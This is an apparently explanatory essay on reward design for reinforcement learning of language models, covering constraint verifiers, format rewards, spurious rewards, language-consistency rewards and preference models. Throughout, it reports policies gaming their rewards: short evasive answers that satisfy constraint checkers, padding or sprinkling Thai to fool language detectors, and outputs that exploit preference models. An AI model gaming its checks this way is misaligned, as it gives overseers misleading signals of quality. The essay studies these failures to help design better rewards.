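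Models with higher constraint scores tended to have lower quality scores. This comparison can't show that training on such constraints caused the problem, because the models differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore trained models in five configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts with one to five constraints. The average results on IFBench were:

| Training | Constraint score (0–100) | Quality (1–10) |
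|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Verifier reward with CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

The researchers' fix, CALIF, uses the frozen reference model to calculate how likely a response would be if the prompt contained the request without the constraint. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," for example, gets a low likelihood as a reply to a request for an explanation.

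Simply rewarding likelihood led the policy to repeat predictable phrases, so CALIF sets a range for it. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it, and the likelihoods of these two answers become the lower and upper limits. A response that meets every constraint earns a reward of 1.1 if its likelihood is within the range, 1 if it is below and 0 if it is above.

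An evasive response can still receive a reward of 1 under this scheme. The 0.1 bonus, like other small rewards under GRPO, matters most when every response in a group meets all the constraints. CALIF kept quality at about its original level but raised the constraint score less than half as much as the verifier reward alone did. Some of the verifier reward's extra gain may have been worthless, since empty answers also count towards the constraint score.

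*LIFT* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a verifier that checked only the constraints, and the model's median response fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and 18 by step 390. By step 390, 38% of its responses to held-out prompts had fewer than 30 words yet scored at least 0.8 out of 1. With the paper's own training set, the median stayed above 380 words and no response was both that short and that high-scoring.

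Another option is to add a reward for answering the request. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, suggests combining the verifier with a preference model for this purpose. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) argues that this combination sacrifices some instruction-following for general ability. It instead checks whether the response serves the intent of the instruction, and adds "trip wires" to detect exploits.

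### Whether a separate format reward is needed

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used no format reward in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO on about 129,000 problems, mostly in mathematics and reasoning, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The prompt described the tags and ended with the opening reasoning tag. The models often followed this format from the start, and soon did so almost always.

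Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's own R1-Zero-style model, trained from the same base, scored 47.0%, and the new model needed a tenth as many training steps. This shows that a model can do well without a separate format reward. It doesn't show that leaving the reward out helped, because the two teams also used different algorithms and data.

The reward in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* also depended on format. The verifier checked only the text inside the answer tags, so a correct answer anywhere else earned 0. Unlike a separate format reward, this rule gave no reward for a well-formatted wrong answer.

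Hu and colleagues go further and call this minimal reward optimal, arguing that it leaves no room for reward hacking. That claim is too strong, since a policy can also exploit a correctness check. Their narrower point, that each extra term gives the policy something else to exploit, is more convincing. In their preliminary experiments, more complicated rewards were also unnecessary.

Whether a correctness reward can teach the layout depends on how often the model already uses it. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its rollouts but uses the answer tags in only 5%. If the two are independent, 1% of rollouts earn the correctness reward. A group of 16 then has about a 15% chance of containing at least one rewarded rollout, and the policy learns nothing from the other 85% of groups. If the model uses the tags in 90% of rollouts, the chance rises to about 96%.

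A separate format reward would help in the first case. About 56% of groups would contain at least one well-formatted response, so the policy could learn the layout before it often got an answer right inside the tags. In the second case, the policy would have little left to learn about the format. A developer can tell which case applies by sampling responses before training, and can often fix a low rate of correct formatting with a better prompt or a few worked examples. Some models in the tool-calling runs described earlier learned the format late or not at all, which suggests that the low-rate case occurs in practice.

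There is little direct evidence that a format reward helps. Zhang and colleagues found no rigorous experiments, as of May 2025, that isolated its benefit. They also cite *Open-Reasoner-Zero* as showing that the format reward reaches its maximum within about 60 steps. But that run had no format reward, so the plateau was in the share of responses in the right format.

### When learning a format looks like learning to reason

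Learning the answer format can raise a model's test score even if its reasoning hasn't improved. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems but boxes only two-thirds of its answers, at the same rate for right and wrong ones. A program that reads only boxed answers would score it at 40%. Training it to box every answer would raise the score to 60%.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how far rewards that ignore correctness could take a model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and changed only the reward. One version gave 1 to any response with a non-empty box, whatever was in it. Another gave each response 0 or 1 at random. A third rewarded only answers that matched a wrong label. The gains, in percentage points, were:

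| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Random | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |

Some discussions use the earlier MATH-500 figures that the team announced in May 2025. Those gains were 24.6 points for correct answers, 19.8 for boxed answers and 15.8 for random rewards, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the researchers. The format reward did better than random rewards in these results but worse in the later ones.

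The ranking also depends on when training stops. In the paper's analysis at step 150, the format-trained model had reached 71.4% and the randomly rewarded one 65.0%. After 300 steps, when the gains in the table were measured, the format-trained model was at 63.2% and the randomly rewarded one at 70.8%. I wouldn't read much into the difference between these two rewards. It matters more that both produced large gains without any information about which answers were right.

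Boxing alone doesn't explain this. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, though it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it reasoned only in words. Training on any of the three rewards that ignore correctness made code more common. With the reward for correct answers, code use rose, then fell below its starting level.

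By step 150 of the format run, the model had switched from words to code on 152 of the 500 test problems. Its correct answers on those problems rose from 36 to 119, which accounts for about three-quarters of its total improvement. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if the response contained no Python, the gain disappeared. When the reward used correct labels, the model still improved under the same restriction, so it could learn something beyond using code more often.

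The starting score of 49.4% was also unusually easy to raise. Requiring the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, even a meaningless prompt could add 19.4 points compared with Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, for their choice of baseline. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with worked examples in its prompt, which can be added without any training.

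### Why Qwen, and what later work found

Llama and OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse with the same rewards, which ignored correctness. Several of these models never wrote code to solve the problems. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its responses, but was right only 21% of the time when it did, compared with 40% when it reasoned in words. Rewarding format alone made that model worse, but rewarding boxed answers in responses without Python improved it by 8.9 points.

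Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing code, which helped it in these experiments, had caused trouble in *Logic-RL*. Xie and colleagues considered starting from the same model, but its code blocks kept breaking their strict format rules, so they chose another Qwen model.

Random rewards favour no habit over another, so their effect needs a further explanation. Shao and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's clipping. With the usual setting of 0.2, once a token's probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.72, clipping blocks further downward pushes. The upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks the upward pushes. For a token that starts at 0.01, the limits are 0.008 and 0.012, so clipping can block pushes in both directions. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so on average clipping favours what the model already tends to do. In runs without clipping,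 accuracy rose or fell by chance.

Gupta and Joshi describe two competing explanations. One is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that such training leads Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers. The AIME 2025 results fit this explanation. The questions were written after the models' training data ended, and rewards other than correct labels changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

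The other explanation is that any sufficiently strong model can benefit from random rewards, and that the clipping effect is too small to matter. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also concluded that random rewards can help a model that hasn't seen the test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that, in experiments on OLMo-2, the effect of random rewards depended on the starting model and the information in the prompt. The effect of random rewards probably isn't unique to Qwen, though its size on MATH-500 may be.

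These doubts affect much of the research on reward design, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing a new reward on more than one model family, on problems newer than the model, and against models trained with random and format-only rewards. If a new reward improves a Qwen model's mathematics score by 15 points and a reward for boxed answers improves it by 14, the new reward has probably taught the model little about mathematics.

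## The language-consistency reward and its cost

A response can pass every format check and still be hard to follow because its reasoning switches between languages. Developers discourage this with a language-consistency reward, like the one used for R1, that favors reasoning in a target language, usually the language of the question. Like a length reward, it can lower accuracy. The loss seems to be small when the reward only removes stray foreign words and much larger when it stops a model from reasoning in its strongest language.

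### Why a correctness reward changes the language

A correctness reward can indirectly favour a language if the model answers correctly more often when reasoning in it. Suppose a model answers a Ukrainian question 20 times. Ten rollouts reason in Ukrainian, and three of them are right. The other ten reason in English, and six are right. GRPO then gives the English rollouts an average advantage of about 0.30 and the Ukrainian ones about −0.30. The update makes the model more likely to reason in English, and this shift continues for as long as English rollouts succeed more often.

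*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes one such run, which used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K problems translated into Ukrainian. Between about steps 100 and 250, English replaced Ukrainian in the chain of thought and accuracy rose sharply. By the end, Ukrainian's share of the words had fallen from 82.9% to 0.3%, and accuracy had risen by 17.1 points to 70.9%. A smaller Qwen model kept reasoning in Ukrainian and gained only 4.9 points, though the two models differ in other ways.

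Harder problems made the drift worse. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, the Qwen model still wrote 94% of its words in Korean, but that share fell to 14.5% when the researchers added harder problems to the training set.

Models also mix languages within a single chain of thought. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted switches between Chinese and English in answers to Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, switched on 8.8% of the problems, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same developer, switched on 77.4%. In checkpoints from another reinforcement learning run, switching became more common as training went on, and rollouts that switched scored better than others in the same group.

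Most of QwQ's language switches were short. For example, it wrote "undefined" in a Chinese sentence, where the English word takes one token and either Chinese equivalent takes two. It also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes it changed language completely after getting stuck, but often still failed to solve the problem.

### DeepSeek's remedy

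DeepSeek found that language mixing was most common when the training prompts covered several languages. To reduce this, it trained R1 with a language reward, calculated as the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language.

Without a weight to scale it down, this share strongly affects the total reward. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and every response has the right format. A correct solution to a Chinese problem, reasoned entirely in English, earns 1 for accuracy and 0 for language. A wrong solution reasoned entirely in Chinese earns 0 for accuracy and 1 for language. Their total rewards are equal, so GRPO gives both responses the same advantage.

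A few stray words reduce the reward much less, since a correct solution with 5% of its words in English still gets 1.95. But if the other three solutions in its group of four are correct and entirely in Chinese, its advantage is −1.73, the same as for the only wrong answer in a group of four under a correctness reward.

DeepSeek measured the reward's effect by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model that also mixed languages, with and without it. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward and held steady with it. With the reward, the model scored about the same on the mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on the coding benchmark. *DeepSeek-R1* plots these results as curves and gives no numbers in its text, so it is hard to tell whether the drop in the coding score is larger than the normal variation between runs. DeepSeek kept the reward because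 it made the output more readable.

### Does mixing languages help a model reason?

The argument that the reward harms reasoning is that mixing languages helps a model reason and the reward removes the mixing. If both premises are true, accuracy should fall.

*Logic-RL* contradicts the premise that mixing languages helps. Xie and colleagues found that responses containing certain foreign words generally received lower answer rewards than responses without them. They concluded that mixing languages significantly reduces reasoning ability and recommended penalizing it.

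However, this is a correlation from one training run, and the difficulty of the puzzles could explain it. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on the same kind of puzzle and found that mixing generally increased with the number of islanders. If a model mixes more and fails more on hard puzzles, its mixed responses will score lower on average even if mixing does no harm. In *Logic-RL*, Chinese words also became more common in the English responses during training, while the model was getting better at the puzzles.

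Li and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing responses within GRPO groups, where every rollout answers the same question. They find the opposite pattern, with mixed-language responses doing better. But this is still a correlation, and rollouts that switch languages may differ in other ways, such as length.

Li and colleagues also prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words in its answers to Chinese problems. This restriction lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.6 points but raised it on fill-in questions from China's college entrance examination. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict whether switching languages would help, and using it to guide the model's switches raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

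Experiments that block words in a finished model probably overstate how much a language reward would hurt performance. If a model has learned to write "undefined" in its Chinese reasoning, blocking the word forces it into a continuation it rarely practised. With a language reward, the model can learn over many rollouts to use the Chinese term instead.

Wang, Lange and colleagues restricted the script of the reasoning instead. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, models limited to the question's script did about as well as unrestricted ones. On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, models were least accurate in the native script and did much better when they had to reason in Latin letters or Chinese characters. Allowing both Latin letters and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one, so the benefit seems to come mostly from using a stronger language rather than from mixing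 languages. However, this test can't detect a benefit from mixing languages that share a script, such as French and English.

### Giving up a stronger language

The largest losses occur when a reward moves the whole chain of thought out of English. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. With a correctness reward alone, the model averaged 50.0% accuracy on new questions in these languages, the highest of any method they tried at that size. However, it answered every question in English, so its language consistency was 0%.

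Their own method, M-Thinker, gives −1 to any response in the wrong language or format. For all other responses, the reward is:

reward = correctness × (1 + alignment)

A judge model assigns the alignment score, from 0 to 1, by comparing the intermediate results in M-Thinker's response with those in its own English solution to the same problem. After one round of training, M-Thinker's language consistency was 99.2% and its accuracy was 35.6%. Removing only the language rule lowered consistency to 0% and raised accuracy to 50.2%.

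Because this is an intervention, it shows that the language rule lowered the model's performance by about 15 points. But it compares reasoning in English with reasoning in five other languages, and doesn't test whether mixing languages helps. The rule is also unusually severe, since a correct solution in English earns −1, which is less than the 0 earned by a wrong one in Thai.

A second round of training raised M-Thinker's accuracy to 42.7%. The 7-billion-parameter M-Thinker reached 61.8% after two rounds, compared with 65.9% for the model trained with only the correctness reward. These comparisons favor M-Thinker because the models trained with only the correctness reward had one round.

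Zhang and colleagues also tried a milder reward based on Mistral's, with 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language. The 7B model's results were:

| Language of the question | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy with the language reward | Consistency with the language reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 66.8% | 61.5% | 99.1% |
| French | 65.7% | 57.9% | 99.5% |
| Thai | 65.8% | 50.0% | 90.2% |
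| Japanese | 66.1% | 47.0% | 91.2% |
| Korean | 65.2% | 66.9% | 0.0% |

The 7B model lost between 5 and 19 points in the four languages it learned to use. On Korean questions, it kept reasoning in another language and lost no points. After fine-tuning on worked examples, only 0.6% of its responses to Korean questions had been in Korean, so the language reward probably had almost nothing to reinforce. The smaller model never learned to use any of the five languages with this reward.

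Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, found a similar pattern with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. After reinforcement learning on German problems, the model averaged 61.4% on mathematics questions in six languages, but never reasoned consistently in German. When it was instructed to use the language of the question, German consistency stayed at 0% and average accuracy was 60.5%. Also training it with a language reward weighted equally with correctness raised German consistency to 99.9% but lowered average accuracy to 52.0%.

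The instruction had a larger effect on a model trained on Chinese problems, raising its consistency on Chinese questions from 0% to 99.6% and lowering its average accuracy from 61.3% to 53.7%. In both cases, accuracy fell substantially only when the language of the reasoning changed.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the freedom to mix languages helps the model generalize. The example they print fits a simpler explanation, that the model reasons better in English than in German. The model trained without a language reward solves a German problem by reasoning in English, apart from a few words such as "Kekse" taken from the question. The model trained with the reward reasons in German and makes an arithmetic error.

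Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to reason in the language of each question. On Bengali problems, the share of responses with Bengali reasoning dropped from 97.9% at the easiest level to 1.6% at the next, while accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9%, even though accuracy normally falls on harder problems. This also suggests an advantage to reasoning in a stronger language, but the problems at the two levels were different, so this isn't a controlled test.

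The loss should be smaller if the model is nearly as good in the target language as in English. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this without further training by comparing an instruction to think in the question's language with a stronger method, starting the chain of thought with a sentence in that language. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on French questions, the stronger method raised the share of reasoning in French from 5% to 97% and accuracy from 73% to 75%. For the 7B version on Yoruba questions, it raised the share of Yoruba from 16% to 97%, but accuracy fell from 26% to 8%. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing on this four-option test, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

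### How much mixing the reward removes

DeepSeek's experiment is evidence that the reward reduces mixing, but the finished R1 still mixes languages. Li and colleagues found that R1 switched languages at least once on 27.1% of the Chinese MATH-500 problems, compared with 10.9% for R1-Zero, which had no language reward. They suggest that R1-Zero may have mixed less than DeepSeek had reported because they generated answers by always choosing the most likely token.

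However, only 0.38% of R1's tokens were in the other language, compared with 0.82% of R1-Zero's. This is consistent with how DeepSeek calculates the reward, as the share of words in the target language, which penalizes the amount of foreign text and not the number of switches.

A policy can also score well on a language measure while reasoning mostly in other languages. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained M-Thinker on newer Qwen models. One response from the retrained M-Thinker to a Thai probability question mixes Thai, English and Chinese, with some Korean. It reaches the right answer, but few people could follow it. A standard language detector labelled the response as Thai with almost 100% confidence, but that score doesn't measure how much of the text is in Thai.

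This problem appeared when the researchers added M-Thinker's alignment score, which rewards the policy for matching an English solution. The policy could raise that score by reasoning in English and Chinese while including just enough Thai to satisfy the detector. A similar whole-response check largely worked when they combined it with only a correctness reward, so the language reward didn't cause the problem by itself.

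This casts some doubt on the 99% consistency reported in *Think Natively*, since Zhang and colleagues used the same detector for the reward and the evaluation. Their version requires the detector to find only one language, but the jumbled Thai response would have passed that test too.

### Measuring words, lines or whole responses

Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced the single label with the share of lines in the target language, ignoring lines that contain only mathematics. For example, suppose the target language is Thai and a chain of thought has nine Thai lines of 10 words each and one English line of 90 words. Its word share is 50%, but its line share is 90%. A detector that gives the whole text one label might return either language.

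A policy could exploit the line share by putting all its English reasoning in one long line. The researchers checked for this and found that their model's longest lines were longer than those of most other methods, averaging 223 tokens in French compared with 184 for the model with a whole-response reward. But the detector identified at least 96.7% of these lines as being in the target language, and DeepSeek-V3 found mixed languages in no more than 1.6% of them.

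A word share closes that loophole and also counts foreign words scattered through otherwise Thai lines, which a line detector can miss. But a policy could raise the share by padding. If 900 of 1,000 words are in the target language, repeating the question in that language until it adds another 1,000 words raises the share from 90% to 95% without removing any foreign text. A word share also penalizes useful technical terms, and many words are hard to assign to one language. The word ratio in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* distinguishes languages by script, so it can separate Ukrainian from English but not French from English.

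Another approach is to reward overlap between the model's explanation and a reference explanation. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) does this with references in Swahili, alongside a reward for the correct answer. Text in the wrong language overlaps little with the reference, but so does a valid solution that uses a different method.

The strictness of the language requirement can change which method scores best. On one mathematics test, Wang, Liu and colleagues counted responses that were correct and mostly in the target language. When they required 80% of the lines to be in that language, M-Thinker scored 38.2% and their own method 37.9%. At 95%, M-Thinker fell to 22.9% and their method to 34.3%.

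### The size of the cost

The Progressive Code-Switching (PCS) method introduces the target language gradually. It starts with a model fine-tuned on English solutions in which 30% of the lines have been translated. During reinforcement learning, a correct response earns a reward of 1, plus 0.1 if enough of its lines are in the target language. The required share starts at 10% and rises in steps to 95% as the policy learns to meet it. A wrong response earns at most 0.1, whatever its language.

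The researchers compared PCS with a correctness reward alone and with an added reward of 0.1 for responses in the target language. Averaged over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, the accuracies were:

| Model and test | Correctness reward only | With the 0.1 language reward | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, harder test | 32.9% | 26.8% | 33.0% |
| 4B, easier test | 75.8% | 69.0% | 73.9% |
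| 8B, harder test | 40.0% | 31.8% | 38.3% |
| 8B, easier test | 81.2% | 77.2% | 79.0% |

The ordinary language reward lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Some of that loss may come from the 4,096-token limit on responses during training, because the same reasoning can take more tokens in languages other than English. PCS lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 points and kept at least 95% of lines in the target language. It started from a different model, so the smaller loss can't be attributed entirely to the gradual reward. But when the researchers replaced the rising threshold with a bonus proportional to the share of target-language lines, the model changed language faster and was less accurate throughout training.

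*LANG* (2026) also reports a smaller trade-off between language consistency and accuracy when a model receives hints in the target language during reinforcement learning. By contrast, a method that relies only on prompting raised a 3-billion-parameter model's consistency from 23.3% to 85.1% but reduced its accuracy by 11.3%.

Small accuracy losses in other experiments don't necessarily mean that a model can change language without losing much accuracy, because the language reward may have barely changed the language it used. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, a language reward lowered accuracy on a Korean general-knowledge test by only half a point, from 31.5% to 31.0%, but it raised the share of Korean words only from 71.6% to 75.2%.

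The evidence therefore suggests that the performance loss is near zero in mathematics, and perhaps small in coding, when the reward makes the reasoning language more consistent in a model that already works well in the target language. When the reward moves a small model from English into another language, the model typically loses 4 to 10 points, and the loss can approach 20 in languages it handles less well. These figures come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The French result for the 32B model suggests that larger models may lose less, at least in widely used languages.

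### What readable reasoning is worth

Someone who needs to read the reasoning may accept even a loss of several points. A pupil who asks for help in Greek learns little from a correct solution in English. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) argues that for a Greek reasoning model, the chain of thought is the product, and opaque English reasoning is a defect. Zhao and colleagues also assume that people prefer to inspect reasoning in the language of their question, but they don't test this with users.

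An English-speaking auditor checking a model for errors or misconduct may prefer English reasoning even when the user wrote in Thai, while a mixture of Thai, English and Chinese is hard for almost everyone to read. The auditor could use automatic translation, but it may hide or introduce mistakes.

Readable reasoning is useful to an auditor only if it affects the answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting errors, then checking whether the answers changed. Models depended more on their written reasoning in languages other than English, and larger models depended on it less than smaller ones. A language reward could therefore make a large model's reasoning easier to read without helping an auditor understand much more about how the model reached its answer.

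Someone who reads only the answer doesn't need a language reward on the chain of thought. According to *Show Your Work in Swahili*, CURE-Med, a medical reasoning system for 13 languages, applies its language reward to the final answer. CURE-Med weights correctness at 0.65, language at 0.30 and format at 0.05, so a correct answer in the wrong language earns more than a wrong answer in the right language.

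## When preference scores rise and correctness falls

A language-consistency reward can lower accuracy, but developers can see from its formula what it rewards. A preference model is a large neural network with no such formula, and developers often learn what it rewards only by training a policy on it. When DeepSeek trained a policy on a preference model, the policy got worse at programming.

### What DeepSeek observed

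*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the helpfulness reward trended upward during training while performance on Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests, fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking and gives it as the reason for using preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training. According to DeepSeek, the helpfulness model may have systematic biases, so the policy can learn responses that score well but that people don't prefer, and complex reasoning can suffer.

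The drop is measured objectively, since a program either passes the contest's tests or fails them. But the evidence is a single plot. The accompanying text includes no numbers for either trend and no mention of repeat runs. It also omits which prompts the helpfulness model scored, whether a correctness reward was active at the same time, and what the high-scoring responses looked like. R1's Codeforces rating rose by 283 points over its last stage, so the decline either came from a different run or was smaller than the gains from the rule-based steps.

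The plot doesn't establish reward hacking, either. The chat responses may really have been improving while programming skill declined for some other reason. DeepSeek could have checked by asking people to compare chat responses from early and late in the run. If people liked the late ones no better, despite their higher scores, the policy was exploiting the helpfulness model. If they preferred the late ones, the helpfulness model was working as intended, and the policy was getting better at chat at the expense of programming.

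Gao, Schulman and Hilton made a comparison of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized a policy against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed this curve:

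gold score = d × (α − β × log d), where d = √KL(policy, starting policy)

Here α describes how fast the policy improves at first, and β describes how quickly that improvement shrinks as the policy drifts from its starting point. Larger reward models, trained on more data, were more robust to this drift.

Both scores in that study rate the same responses, whereas DeepSeek compared a helpfulness reward with performance on a different skill, programming. Overoptimization explains why a preference score can stop tracking quality, but not why programming would get worse. That could happen in at least three ways.

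### A wrong answer can outscore a right one

Most directly, the preference model may score a wrong solution above a right solution to the same problem. This can happen without any bias toward wrong answers if the model detects polish more reliably than errors.

Suppose a polished response beats a plain one in 73% of training pairs where both are equally correct, and a correct response beats a wrong one in only 60% of pairs where both are equally polished, because the judge often misses the error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to score gaps of about 1 and 0.4. If the two effects add, the polished but wrong response ending in "78" scores about 0.6 higher than the curt, correct "77", and the preference model gives it a 64% chance of winning.

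*The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly argues that raters often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over an accurate one that admits doubt, and that reward models therefore learn to score confidence above caution. The paper does not measure this effect.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks one. In one example, a long response with several steps of mathematical reasoning reached the wrong answer and ignored the required format, but the reward model ranked it at the 99.8th percentile of all the responses it scored. The paper concludes that reward models can give high scores for length rather than quality, especially when N is large and more elaborate responses are available. Its remedy favors responses that resemble the good ones in the training data.

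This is one case, and the percentile compares responses to many different questions. GRPO compares only responses to the same question, so an incorrect response with a high overall percentile would do no harm if the correct responses to that question scored even higher.

DeepSeek matched response lengths, which removed an overall advantage for long answers. The reward model could still favor length within one kind of prompt, though, if longer responses won on requests for explanations and shorter ones won elsewhere. Matching lengths also doesn't control for confidence or layout. More importantly for programming, all the helpfulness pairs came from non-reasoning questions, so the reward model had little chance to learn what a correct solution to a hard problem looks like.

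Even a preference model that seldom makes this mistake can mislead GRPO, because the policy samples many responses and reinforces the highest-scoring ones. Suppose 5% of wrong solutions have a kind of polish that makes them outscore every correct solution, and correct solutions outscore the other wrong ones. The preference model then ranks 95% of right–wrong pairs correctly. But when eight of the 16 solutions in a group are wrong, the chance that at least one has this polish, and so a wrong solution gets the highest advantage, is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Training makes such solutions more common, and once they make up 20% of the wrong ones, the chance is 83%.

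A report on a language model called Beam gives a formula for how a behavior spreads under GRPO. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch changes the behavior's log-weight, roughly the logarithm of how strongly the policy favors it, by:

change = learning constant × share of rollouts with the behavior × their mean advantage

With the same mean advantage, an exploit that appears in 1% of rollouts is reinforced a twentieth as strongly as it would be at 20%. An exploit can therefore spread slowly at first and then much faster, which might be why DeepSeek could use a preference reward for 400 steps but had trouble with longer training.

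A developer can test for misranking by sampling the policy's current responses to problems with known answers, then calculating the share of pairs of right and wrong responses in which the wrong one gets the higher preference score. The developer should repeat the test during training, since the policy may start producing kinds of wrong answers that were too rare to matter at first.

Misranking by the helpfulness model could explain DeepSeek's observation only if that model scored programming solutions in that run. In the published recipe, programming prompts received rule-based rewards instead. The helpfulness model could still have misranked answers to factual questions among the general prompts, but R1's results show no consistent sign of this. Over the last training stage, R1's score fell by 3.2 points on a Chinese test of factual questions and rose by 5.2 on an English one.

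### Chat habits can spread to programming

Even if the preference model never scores a programming solution, it can change how the policy writes one. Suppose the highest-scoring chat responses contain brief deliberation followed by a confident, tidy summary. GRPO reinforces both. Since the same network solves programming problems, it may start to deliberate less on those too, and it will then catch fewer of its own mistakes.

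In DeepSeek's second round of fine-tuning, examples on general prompts averaged about 1,420 tokens and programming examples about 7,440. A policy that began to answer programming problems the way it answers general prompts could lose much of its reasoning.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* offers a way to measure this kind of spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study traits that become more common during training even though the reward doesn't target them. They derive the change from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that one can read off the text, such as whether a response checks its work, the equation is:

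change in average trait = covariance(ω, trait)

For each response, ω is its probability after the update divided by its probability before. If responses with the trait tend to become more likely, the covariance is positive and the trait becomes more common.

Their main experiment shows that a correctness reward can also spread an unwanted trait. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and they varied how often it was right. When the suggestion was right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. This makes sense for a weak model, because following the suggestion earns more reward than guessing blindly among four options, which is right only a quarter of the time. The Price equation closely tracked the change.

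The model in that experiment learned and showed the habit on the same kind of problem. Chat habits can harm programming only if they carry over from one kind of prompt to another. An experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues suggests that they can. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave dangerous advice on subjects unrelated to programming, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts. That training was deliberately harmful, so a habit of writing tidy summaries may not carry over as widely.

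The Price equation can test for this directly. A developer would sample solutions to programming problems, update the policy on chat prompts alone, and calculate ω for each solution. Suppose that half the solutions include a check, and that 60% of these are correct, compared with 40% of the unchecked ones. If the chat update multiplies the probability of each unchecked solution by 1.1 and of each checked one by 0.9, the results are:

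| | Before the chat update | After | Covariance with ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions without a check | 50% | 55% | 0.05 |
| Correct solutions | 50% | 49% | −0.01 |

The chat update has made the policy worse at programming, even though no wrong program received a reward. The numbers are invented, and a real update would usually be much smaller, but the effects of hundreds of updates could add up.

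DeepSeek used a cruder measure during R1-Zero's training. It counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's reasoning and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. If the count fell on programming problems during preference training, that would suggest that habits from chat were spreading to programming.

This explanation fits the published recipe, which trained the same network on chat and programming prompts. Nvidia's experience with Nemotron 3 Nano suggests that scoring only the final summary might not have prevented the problem.

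### Programming skill can erode

The policy can also get worse at programming without any change in style. Training on chat changes parameters that programming depends on, so the policy gradually loses the ability to solve some problems. The correctness reward normally restores this ability, but only when the batch includes programming problems on which some of the policy's attempts succeed and others fail.

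Adding chat prompts can reduce this repair considerably. If the policy solves 60% of the problems in a batch of 32 reasoning problems on every attempt, those problems have no effect on the update, which leaves about 13 that do. If chat prompts fill half the batch, only about six remain. R1's penalty on drift was also weak, so little else kept the policy near its earlier behavior.

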